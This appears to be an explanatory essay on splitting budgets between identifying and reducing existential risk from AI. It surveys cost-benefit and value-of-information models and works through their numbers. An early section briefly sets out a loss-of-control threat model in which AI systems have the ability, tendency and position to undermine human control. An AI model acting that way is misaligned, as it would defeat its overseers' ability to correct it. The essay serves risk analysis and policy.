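# Dividing Resources Between Identifying and Reducing Existential Risks from AI Under Deep Uncertainty

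## The choice between finding AI dangers and reducing them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or do permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Governments, companies and charities that take this possibility seriously can fund identification, which finds, describes or measures a possible danger, or mitigation, which makes a danger less likely or less harmful. Money and skilled people are scarce, so more work on one usually means less on the other, and more on either leaves less for everything else a society wants.

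Some institutions already face this choice. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives as examples the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act, and national AI safety institutes. These bodies have to divide limited resources among several kinds of AI risk. According to the paper, they cannot rely on probability estimates alone, because information is incomplete and the possible losses are lopsided. Experts give estimates when surveyed, but their answers differ widely.

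### What makes a risk existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) recounts that he meant a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord defined it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions cover more than extinction. They include a collapse from which civilisation never recovered and a dystopia that nobody could ever overthrow, but not a war that killed millions and left the survivors able to rebuild.

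Such a war could still be what Ord calls an existential risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI far weaker than a human mind could already be such a factor, for instance by contributing to an arms race in which rival states cut corners on safety. If they are right, much more is worth investigating than whether a system could take over.

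Most accounts of how AI might cause an existential catastrophe follow one of three routes. The simplest is misuse, where people use AI to do deliberate harm, such as making a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only by accepting extreme losses. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, names three conditions for loss of control. The systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position in the world that gave them the chance to do so.

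The remaining route is a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government, which Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) could happen without any single leap in what AI can do. Institutions serve human interests partly because they need human workers, voters and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less and drift away from serving their interests. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic version, in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford the basics of life. Much of the remedy would then lie in how society absorbs AI and provides for people, rather than in changes a safety engineer could make to a model.

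### Identification and mitigation in practice

Identification includes forecasting, such as estimating when AI systems will be able to carry out a cyberattack without help. It also includes threat modelling, in which analysts map the steps by which someone could use a system to cause harm. Meta does this to anticipate misuse of its models. A third example is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave. Bengio and colleagues put red-teaming under a separate heading, "risk analysis and evaluation", because it measures a danger that someone has already described. The distinction matters little for a budget, since both steps produce knowledge that makes people safer only if someone acts on it.

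Mitigation includes alignment training, which tries to make a model's behaviour match what its developers intend, and vetting users, so that only trusted people can use a model's most dangerous abilities. It also includes measures outside the AI system. For example, a government can restrict the sale of materials needed for a biological attack, which helps even if every safeguard on the model fails.

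Plenty of work both finds dangers and reduces them. For example, a red team may find a way around a model's safeguards, after which the developers fix the flaw and test again. In a larger case in 2025, several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards because the tests had failed to show that the models were safe, even though they had not shown that the models were dangerous.

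*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* goes further and treats better knowledge of the risk as a safeguard in its own right. That seems too strong, because a regulator who learns of a danger but has no power to act on it gains very little. Still, the claim is a good reason not to treat the two budgets as unrelated.

### Known odds, unknown odds and deep uncertainty

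In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A casino faces risk in Knight's sense, and a fire insurer with decades of records more or less does too.

When the odds are known, the standard tool is expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5 million has an expected loss of $5,000 (0.001 × $5 million), so an owner who cared only about averages would pay up to $5,000 to remove the risk. The same arithmetic shows why even an unlikely catastrophe can deserve attention, a point that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen take from Bostrom. If a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it saves an expected 8,000 of the roughly 8 billion people alive, not counting future generations. But if the true reduction is one in a billion,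 the expected saving is 8 lives, and nobody has a record that would show which figure is right.

Uncertainty is harder to deal with when the odds are unknown. If you draw a ball from an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportion, you know the possible outcomes and how the draw works, but you have no firm basis for a probability.

Deep uncertainty is worse again, because people may not even agree about what is in the urn. The term, in the sense used here, comes from the work of Robert Lempert and others at RAND, an American policy research organisation. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

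- the right model of how the system works
- the probabilities to put into the model
- how to value the possible outcomes

Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that decision-makers in a fast-changing world should use several models side by side and keep learning after they decide.

AI catastrophe meets all three conditions. Its probability is hard to estimate because no AI system has ever caused an existential catastrophe, so there is no record of past cases like the one fire insurers use. Nobody could correct the forecast after an extinction, either, because nobody would survive it. Smaller accidents and laboratory experiments offer evidence, but inferring the risk of an existential catastrophe from them depends on a model.

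AI also changes while people study it, so an estimate of the danger from one generation of models may be little help in judging the next. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, reported that AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By late 2026, the strongest systems were often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

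Experts disagree most about how an AI catastrophe would happen. Some researchers think that loss of control could plausibly end in human extinction. Others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that people monitoring the systems would catch the problem in time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual catastrophe, in which each harm feeds the next and hardly anyone resists. Jedlička argues that people would organise, protest and demand new laws, and that the decline might slow, branch or reverse. But Jedlička also expects that the mere anticipation of very powerful AI could set off serious social conflict.

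The dispute affects spending. A society that fears a sudden takeover would want secure computers and reliable ways to shut AI systems down. If it fears a slow loss of influence, it would look more closely at employment and political institutions, and if Jedlička is right, it might want to prepare for unrest. No single test could settle which of these is the best use of money.

People disagree about the value of the outcomes too. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) found that published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe ranged from $10 billion to infinity, partly because researchers meant different things by "catastrophe". (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk, a wider category that includes any event that could seriously damage civilisation worldwide.) The right budget would therefore depend heavily on which estimate was used.

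Researchers can describe plausible routes to disaster, test for some of the abilities those routes require, and learn which safeguards fail. But they cannot yet turn that knowledge into one set of odds that everyone accepts.

### Why markets supply too little of both

A lower chance of human extinction is what economists call a public good. Those who do the work pay for it, but everyone benefits whether or not they paid, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's.

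Suppose an AI company could spend $100 million on safeguards that would cut the world's expected losses by $10 billion. If the company's owners and customers receive a thousandth of that benefit, or $10 million, the company comes out $90 million behind, even though the world gains a hundred times what the safeguards cost.

Bengio and colleagues describe several features of the AI industry that make the problem worse. Harms may be spread thinly, arrive late or be hard to trace, and they often fall on people who never bought the product. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Governments can face the same pressure if they think other countries will not take comparable precautions. In ordinary industries, lawsuits correct some of this by making firms pay for the damage they do. With AI, responsibility is split among the firms that build,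 adapt and deploy a model, so a victim may struggle to show who was at fault. Lawsuits also offer no remedy for extinction, since no courts would remain to award damages.

Identification has the same problem. Rivals and governments can use a published warning for free, so it is hard for researchers to earn back the cost of finding the danger. A discovery can also hurt the company that makes it, since proof that its own model is dangerous may delay a product. Outsiders have less reason to ignore dangers, but they often lack the information to find them. Developers keep much of what they know about training and internal tests private, and building a leading model from scratch to replicate their work independently costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which most universities cannot afford.

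Companies have a commercial reason to find and fix ordinary faults, because customers want products that work. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models in 2025, mostly without any legal duty to do so, and some private money already goes to both finding and reducing AI dangers. The shortfall should be largest where the harm would fall on strangers or future generations, and existential risk is the extreme case. This gives governments and charities a reason to step in, but it does not settle how much they should spend or how they should divide it.

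### Two decisions in a row

Barrett presents the division of resources as a decision tree, a diagram in which each fork is either a choice or a matter of chance. The first fork is the choice of whether to fund research to find out if the risk is high or low, and the second is the choice of whether to pay to reduce the risk.

A society that skips the research has to decide whether to pay to reduce the risk without knowing how high the risk is. If it pays, the money does a lot of good when the risk is high, but most of it is wasted when the risk is low. If it doesn't pay, it saves its money when the risk is low but leaves itself exposed to a serious danger when the risk is high. A society that does the research learns whether the risk is high or low before making this second choice, so it can pay only when the risk is high.

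Suppose mitigation takes 10 units of resources and prevents expected losses of 30 units if the risk is high but only 2 if the risk is low. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected benefit is 16 units (half of 30 plus half of 2). This is more than 10, so a society with no further information should mitigate. If it first learned that the risk was low, it would keep the 10 units and accept the expected loss of 2.

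The tree helps show what research is for, but it leaves out much of what makes AI difficult. The example assumes even odds, which people under deep uncertainty cannot agree on. Barrett acknowledges that real research seldom gives a clean answer. For simplicity, his calculations also assume that the yearly risk stays constant over the period in question. That is reasonable for his asteroid example, but much less so for a technology that may have changed by the time the study is finished. As a result, governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." A society can also fund research and risk reduction at the same time, as most real budgets do.

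People who accept all of this still disagree widely about how to spend the money. Some argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, using the values governments already place on preventing deaths, justifies large spending on mitigation now. Others would study first, because research costs far less than mitigation and could show which large mitigation expenses would be wasted. A third group wants to start work early because nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive and some preparations take years. Followers of Lempert's approach look for plans that would do acceptably well under many different assumptions, rather than for the single best budget. Sceptics would give AI catastrophe a smaller share because they find the case for it speculative and think other problems have a stronger claim to the money.

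## The view that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies large spending

Governments decide how much to pay to save lives when they set car safety standards and pollution limits. The case for large spending on AI risk uses the same cost-benefit method, and it doesn't depend on unusual ethical views or even on believing that disaster is likely.

Stanford economist Charles Jones makes the most direct version of this argument in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He found that in most of the cases he modelled, the United States should spend at least 1% of its gross domestic product (GDP) on reducing the risk from AI every year for about a decade.

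### The price of a small risk of death

The method starts from willingness to pay, the most people would pay to eliminate a given risk. Economists estimate this from surveys or infer it from behavior, such as the higher wages workers demand for dangerous jobs and the money families spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets.

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It applies to small cuts in risk spread over many people and isn't an amount anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million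 to $16.5 million.

Jones values a life at $10 million. If AI gives each person a 1% chance of dying, removing that risk is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person. This is more than a year's US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But the spending protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more, so it need not come out of one year's income. If the danger would arrive some time in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimates that spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate.

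That is the value of removing the whole risk. How much a society should spend depends on how much of the risk its money can remove.

### When to stop spending

Jones imagines a typical person who divides an income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and survivors go on to enjoy the rest of their lives. The person should keep adding to the safety budget until the last dollar does as much good there as it would have done as ordinary consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this gives the condition

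s/(1−s) = (elasticity of risk to spending) × (risk) × (value of life relative to consumption)

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term compares the value of a person's remaining life with one year's consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a head each year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones then picks values that he considers low, an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

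0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

An example in dollars shows why spending should stop at this point. For a person who consumes $56,000, 1.8% is about $1,000, and raising that by 1% costs another $10. With an elasticity of 0.01, the extra $10 lowers the risk by one ten-thousandth, from 1% to 0.9999%. That is a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of death, which at $10 million a life is worth $10, the same as it costs. A person spending only $500 could get the same benefit for $5, and so should spend more.

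### How much risk the money removes

A fixed elasticity is too simple for large budgets, because returns diminish and some of the risk may be beyond anyone's power to remove. For his main results Jones therefore uses a fuller formula for the risk that remains when each of N people spends x:

δ(x) = (1−φ)δ0 + φδ0·e^(−αNx)

Here δ0 is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove. The first part of the formula is the risk that no amount of spending can remove, and the second part shrinks as spending grows, quickly at first and then more slowly, at a rate set by α.

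Few people have any feel for α, so Jones sets it by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on the problem. He calls this fraction ξ. His baseline values are:

- a risk of 1% if nobody acts (δ0)
- half of that risk removable (φ = 0.5)
- half of the removable part gone after a year's GDP (ξ = 0.5)
- ten years until the danger arrives (T = 10)
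- a life worth $10 million, with no value on future generations

So one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second year's would lower it to 0.625%.

At these values, the best budget in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and leaves a risk of 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending each year (share of GDP) | Risk that remains |
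|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Twenty years until the danger arrives | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

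The optimal budget for AI safety falls if spending is less effective, because each dollar then buys less risk reduction. It also falls if spending is much more effective, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the possible reduction.

Sometimes the right amount is zero. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

ξT × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay here means the value, in years of GDP, of eliminating the removable part of the risk. Ten years from now a typical 40-year-old will have fewer years left to lose, so Jones lowers the value of a life from 180 years of consumption to about 120. Half of a 1% risk is removable, so willingness to pay is 0.5% of 120, or 0.6. The baseline score is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the score would be 0.3, so the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety, and later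 dollars would buy even less.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When Jones raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the best budget was zero in only 12.8% of the runs.

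Despite these results, Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't name the right number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year. In slides from August 2025, he called it straightforward to justify spending a third of that, about $100 billion.

### Whether the baseline budget pays for itself

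The baseline figures are inconsistent. On Jones's assumptions, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 a person, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person. Spending that much would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, yet the model's best budget is more than one and a half times a year's GDP.

The model seems to use inconsistent units. It treats the ten years before the danger arrives as one period, so a share of income means a share of ten years' income, but Jones compares the value of a life with one year's consumption. This makes life look ten times as valuable, relative to the money spent, as the $10 million figure implies. The T in the test for zero spending has the same effect, because it includes the extra safety bought by ten years of spending but not the tenfold cost. Without the T, the baseline scores 0.5 × 0.6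 = 0.3, and the right budget is zero. The table and the simulations use the same equation, so their percentages are probably too high for their assumptions.

This weakens the particular numbers more than the general argument. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. (People dispute how much weight such answers deserve.) If the risk were 5% and the other assumptions stayed the same, spending a year's GDP would lower it by 1.25 percentage points. That reduction would be worth $125,000 a person, so the spending would pass a cost-benefit test.

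It could also pass if safety were cheaper. Suppose a tenth of a year's GDP, rather than a whole year's, were enough to halve the removable risk. With the units matched and the initial risk back at 1%, Jones's equation then gives a best budget of about 2% of GDP a year for ten years. For the United States, that is still more than $600 billion a year.

The answer depends mostly on how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Jones assumed the values of φ and ξ. In his simulations, he treated every value in a wide range as equally likely, which is a reasonable way to express ignorance but adds no evidence. No country has ever spent even 1% of its GDP on AI safety, so we can't check the formula against experience, and people disagree about what the much smaller sums spent so far have achieved.

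The 8.1% average also assumes that society knows, in each simulation, how large the risk is and how effectively spending reduces it, and picks the best budget for that case. If half the cases called for spending 16% of GDP and the other half for spending nothing, 8% wouldn't necessarily be the best budget for a society that didn't know which case it faced. To find the best single budget, Jones would have to test each candidate against all the cases at once.

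What the money would buy is also uncertain. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, observes in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops. If the main remedy is to build AI more slowly, much of the loss will come from delayed benefits, such as new medicines, and this loss never appears in a safety budget. Lashkari also criticises the model for treating the decision as a single choice, when in practice a society would learn about the danger over time and could change course.

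### Covid and asteroids as guides

Jones cites Covid-19 as evidence that people will pay on this scale. During the pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He argues that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if the risk from AI is at least as large.

The comparison is loose, as Jones partly concedes. The pandemic was fairly short, and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Lashkari adds that Covid was plainly killing people and that the costs of responding were well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what to invest in.

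*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) raises a different problem with the pandemic comparison. People who stayed at home protected themselves more than anyone else, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Preventing human extinction, by contrast, is a public good. The amount Americans will pay to protect Americans may therefore be a poor guide to what they would pay to protect everyone.

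The value of a statistical life has a similar weakness. Economists derive it from small risks to individuals, so Jones has to assume that losing all of humanity is exactly as bad as the sum of the separate deaths. Many people would say it is worse, since nobody would be left to carry on. Chevalier worries, based on evidence from asteroids, that governments behave as if it were less bad.

Chevalier estimates, generously, that the United States has spent $3 billion on learning to find and deflect dangerous asteroids. She guesses that this halved the risk, lowering by about 12 in a million the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the US population within ten years. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,100 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's benchmark for a life ten years from now is $7.5 million, ten times as much.

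Americans may value avoiding extinction more than their government's spending suggests. Someone who buys a loaf of bread for $1 might have been willing to pay $5. A low price shows a low value only if the buyer could have bought more at the same price and chose not to, which Chevalier assumes to make the calculation possible. She also cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. The public may find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough to prevent a very unlikely disaster, or each country may hope that another will pay. Both problems would be worse for AI, where the probability is in dispute and countries are competing, so even a sound cost-benefit case might not persuade governments to spend the money.

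### The case without distant generations

Jones's baseline gives no weight to people who are not yet alive. Shulman and Thornley also leave them out, for a political reason. Longtermism is the view that making the far future go well should be a major moral priority, and some longtermists argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that a government that based policy on this argument would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for minuscule reductions in the risk, and that voters would remove it from office.

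They argue that the interests of people alive today are enough. Their subject is any catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, whether through nuclear war, a pandemic or AI. They propose a package of measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they estimate that it would lower the risk of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The value of that cut follows in a few steps:

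1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people gives each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying, so a cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If all the benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

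Under these cautious assumptions, the package passes a cost-benefit test, and about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. If the package instead cuts risk by 0.5 percentage points, a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley don't think governments would lose much by ignoring the longtermist argument. The best measures against extinction also save lives soon, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would already fund them, and further measures would achieve less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. If safer laboratories halved the first chance, they would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. But if a monitoring system had already halved the second chance, the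 same laboratories would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a point.

As with Jones, the weakest part of the argument is its estimate of what the money achieves. The cut of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, which Shulman and Thornley defend by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. If the true figure were 1 in 2,000, the benefits would fall to $323 billion, and a package costing $400 billion would fail the cautious version of the test.

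The chapter also gives less support to large spending on AI than its total of about $320 billion suggests. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of that, and nearly all the rest goes to defence against pandemics, which Shulman and Thornley say would be worth buying just to prevent another Covid. By their cautious method, though, the AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000. Their argument makes a strong case for spending $1 billion a year on AI, but it falls far short of justifying Jones's hundreds of billions.

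### What people would give up for a safe future

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much larger sums because they think much more is at stake. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. If it is aligned with human goals, the economy grows by between 5% and 40% a year and people become very rich. If it isn't, humanity may die out. Growiec and Prettner then ask what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to guarantee the good outcome.

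In their low-risk case, there is a 1% chance of extinction as soon as AI takes over and a further 1% chance that an AI nobody can correct causes extinction 50 years later. They find that people should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove both risks. The figure depends heavily on growth and on how much people care about the future, ranging from about 12% to more than 98% across the cases they calculate. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, it is 25%.

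Much of the difference from Jones comes from different valuations of what extinction would destroy. Jones starts from the value that Americans put on their lives today, while Growiec and Prettner count an endless and increasingly rich future. They also assume that wellbeing rises without limit as people grow richer, which they regard as the cautious assumption. They think it more realistic that wellbeing levels off, in which case people would still lose everything in an extinction but gain little from faster growth. People would then either refuse to build such AI or give up almost all their consumption to make it safe.

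Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But their percentages, like Jones's $100,000, measure what complete safety would be worth, and their model has no equivalent of Jones's formula for how much safety a given budget can buy. Someone might be willing to pay 10% of their income for a cure and still be right to refuse a treatment that doesn't work. The result shows that a 1% risk is worth taking seriously and sets an upper limit on sensible spending, but it doesn't show that spending close to that limit would be wise.

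### Several catastrophes at once

Dangers other than AI could also justify large budgets, and money spent on one is not available for the others. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that, because of this, the usual rule of paying for anything whose benefit exceeds its cost no longer holds.

In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, each of two catastrophes is certain to halve future consumption unless society prevents it. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. They assume that a loss lowers welfare more when people are poorer. If consumption today starts at 100, the choices are as follows.

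| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 25 | −5.00 |
| One | 65 | 32.5 | −4.62 |
| Both | 42 | 42 | −4.73 |

Each of two identical catastrophes is worth preventing on its own, because people would give up 40% of consumption to prevent it and prevention costs only 35%. But once people have paid to prevent one, they are poorer and their future is less bleak, so they would give up only 33% of what they have left to prevent the other. They should therefore prevent only one.

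Martin and Pindyck also tried rough figures for seven dangers, including a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism and climate change (but not AI). Preventing each would have passed an ordinary cost-benefit test. With moderate aversion to risk, the best choice was to prevent all but climate change and earthquakes. With stronger aversion, the best set included climate change but no longer included bioterrorism or storms. No simple rule, such as starting with the worst, reliably finds the best set. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) notes that fully accounting for every possible disaster might be too difficult.

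How far spending on AI can be judged on its own depends on the size of the budget. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 0.13% of US GDP a year, too little to make the country noticeably poorer, so it is reasonable to judge it more or less separately. But a government that spent 15.8% of GDP on AI would have to reconsider what it could afford to do about pandemics and nuclear war.

In Martin and Pindyck's model, people survive every catastrophe but are poorer afterwards, so the presence of one danger makes preventing another more valuable. A danger that could kill everyone can have the opposite effect. If an unrelated disaster has a 10% chance of ending humanity soon after AI arrives, surviving AI is worth about 10% less, because the future that follows may be cut short. Jones allows for this by discounting the future more heavily, but he expects the other risks to be too small to change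 his results much.

### A total without a division

None of these models divides money between identification and mitigation. Jones uses a single quantity, x, for everything that might lower the risk. Shulman and Thornley's package would fund both identification, such as a network that looks for new germs in wastewater and research into how AI systems work internally, and mitigation, such as vaccines and arms control. But they estimate one cut in risk for the whole package, so there is no way to tell whether moving a dollar from vaccines to monitoring would save more lives.

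Identifying risks has no value in Jones's model, because in every simulation society already knows how large the risk is, how much of it can be removed and how effectively spending reduces it. But the best budget is zero in a third of the simulations and averages about 12% of GDP in the others. Finding out which case applies before spending might therefore save a society a large share of its GDP, or show that the spending is necessary.

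## The view that study should come before large payments

Since the best level of spending on AI safety is zero in a third of Jones's simulations, the obvious response is to find out more before paying. Some researchers want AI policy to work roughly this way. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) suggest that when experts disagree about a category of AI risk, policymakers can respond by looking for faster ways to produce evidence. Economists measure what such evidence is worth with the value of information, which is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, if people learn something before making it.

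### A worked example

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units, and a mitigation programme that costs 60 units would halve its probability. The risk is either high (2%) or low (0.02%), and nobody knows which.

If the risk is high, the expected loss is 200 units. The programme saves half of that, or 100, so after its cost of 60, society is 40 units better off. If the risk is low, the expected loss is only 2 units, so the programme saves 1 and society is 59 units worse off.

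Now suppose people think there is a 30% chance that the risk is high. Paying for the programme gives an expected result of 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 59 = −29.3, so doing nothing is better. If they could learn the truth first, they would pay for the programme only when the risk was high, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 40 = 12. They should therefore pay up to 12 units for perfect knowledge of whether the risk is high.

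| Chance that the risk is high | Best choice without more knowledge | Expected gain from that choice | Expected gain with perfect knowledge | Value of perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 30% | Do nothing | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 60% | Mitigate | 0.4 | 24 | 23.6 |
| 70% | Mitigate | 10.3 | 28 | 17.7 |
| 95% | Mitigate | 35 | 38 | 3 |

The value of perfect knowledge peaks at about 24 units, when the chance of high risk is just under 60%. At that point, paying for mitigation and not paying look equally good, so learning which is right helps most. Someone who is 95% sure that the risk is high will pay for mitigation anyway, so perfect knowledge would only save them from wasting 59 units in the 5% of cases where the risk is low.

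The general rule is to take the average result of choosing after the truth is out and subtract the expected result of the best choice available now. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, writes it as

value of perfect information = E[max NB] − max E[NB]

where NB is the net benefit of an option, E means the average over everything that might be true, and "max" means picking the best option. For a real study, the data that the study would produce take the place of the truth, and the cost of the study comes off at the end.

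### Tests that are sometimes wrong

No real study gives perfect knowledge. Suppose people again start with a 30% chance that the risk is high, and a test is right 80% of the time, whether the risk is high or low. The test will correctly indicate high risk in 24% of cases (80% of 30%) and falsely indicate it in 14% (20% of 70%). If people mitigate whenever the test indicates high risk, the expected gain is 0.24 × 40 − 0.14 × 59, or about 1.3 units, which is only about a ninth of the gain from perfect knowledge.

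False alarms reduce a test's value because each one loses 59 units. A test that was right 90% of the time would be worth 6.7 units, but one that was right 75% of the time would be worth nothing, because not paying would still be better even after an alarm. People also may not know how accurate a test for AI risk is, since there are no past existential catastrophes to check it against.

### When nobody agrees on the starting odds

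The calculation so far needs a starting probability, and people under deep uncertainty cannot agree on one. Iskandar instead uses a set of probabilities that are all compatible with the evidence and calculates the value of information for each.

Suppose the evidence in the example shows only that the chance of high risk is between 30% and 95%. Perfect knowledge is then worth between 3 and 24 units. Everyone in the dispute should agree to buy it for 2 units and to refuse it at 30. At a price of 10, the decision depends on a probability that the evidence can't settle. So research can be worth buying at a low enough price even when people can't agree on the odds.

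The value of information also depends on how people make decisions when the odds are unclear. A very cautious society might judge each option by its worst expected result across the whole range of probabilities. It would plan as though the chance of high risk were 95%, because its losses are greatest there. It would therefore pay for mitigation straight away, and perfect knowledge would be worth only 3 units to it. Being very unsure about the danger is thus not enough to make study the best first step. In other cases, however, Iskandar shows that the same cautious rule can give information a higher value than it would have under any single probability in the range.

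### Barrett's method for dividing the money

Barrett applied the value of information directly to the question of how much should go to research and how much to reducing risk. His method starts with a fault tree, a diagram of the different events that could each cause a global catastrophe. If the causes are independent, the total probability is

p(total) = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)…

where p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities of the separate causes. When they are all small, the total is close to their sum. The point of putting them in one diagram is that some measures help with several dangers. For example, a large store of food could keep people alive after an asteroid impact, a comet impact or a nuclear war.

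Barrett then ranks measures by how much they lower the total probability per dollar. He doesn't need to put a price on a global catastrophe, because he treats every such catastrophe as equally bad and the price would therefore not affect the ranking.

Research is worth buying if the money spent on research and mitigation together lowers the risk by more per dollar than mitigation alone. Barrett finds the highest price worth paying by setting the two rates equal, which gives

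value of research = C(before) × R(after) / R(before) − C(after)

C is the cost of the measure that looks best, and R is how much it lowers the risk, each taken before or after the research. Barrett averages the result over thousands of simulations. Suppose the best measure known today costs $10 million and lowers the yearly risk by 1 in a million. If research would reveal another measure that costs the same and lowers the risk by 1.5 in a million, the research is worth 10 × 1.5 − 10 = $5 million. Someone who paid that much for the research would spend $15 million to lower the risk by 1.5 in a million, which is still $10 million for each 1-in-a-million cut.

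### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

Barrett illustrated the method by comparing two measures. One, a 30-year programme to track and deflect asteroids, would cost $7.5 billion and protect only against bright asteroids that telescopes can see well in advance. The other, enough food to feed everyone on Earth for a year, would cost $1,800 billion and help against all three dangers. He assumed each measure would remove between 10% and 90% of the risks it applied to.

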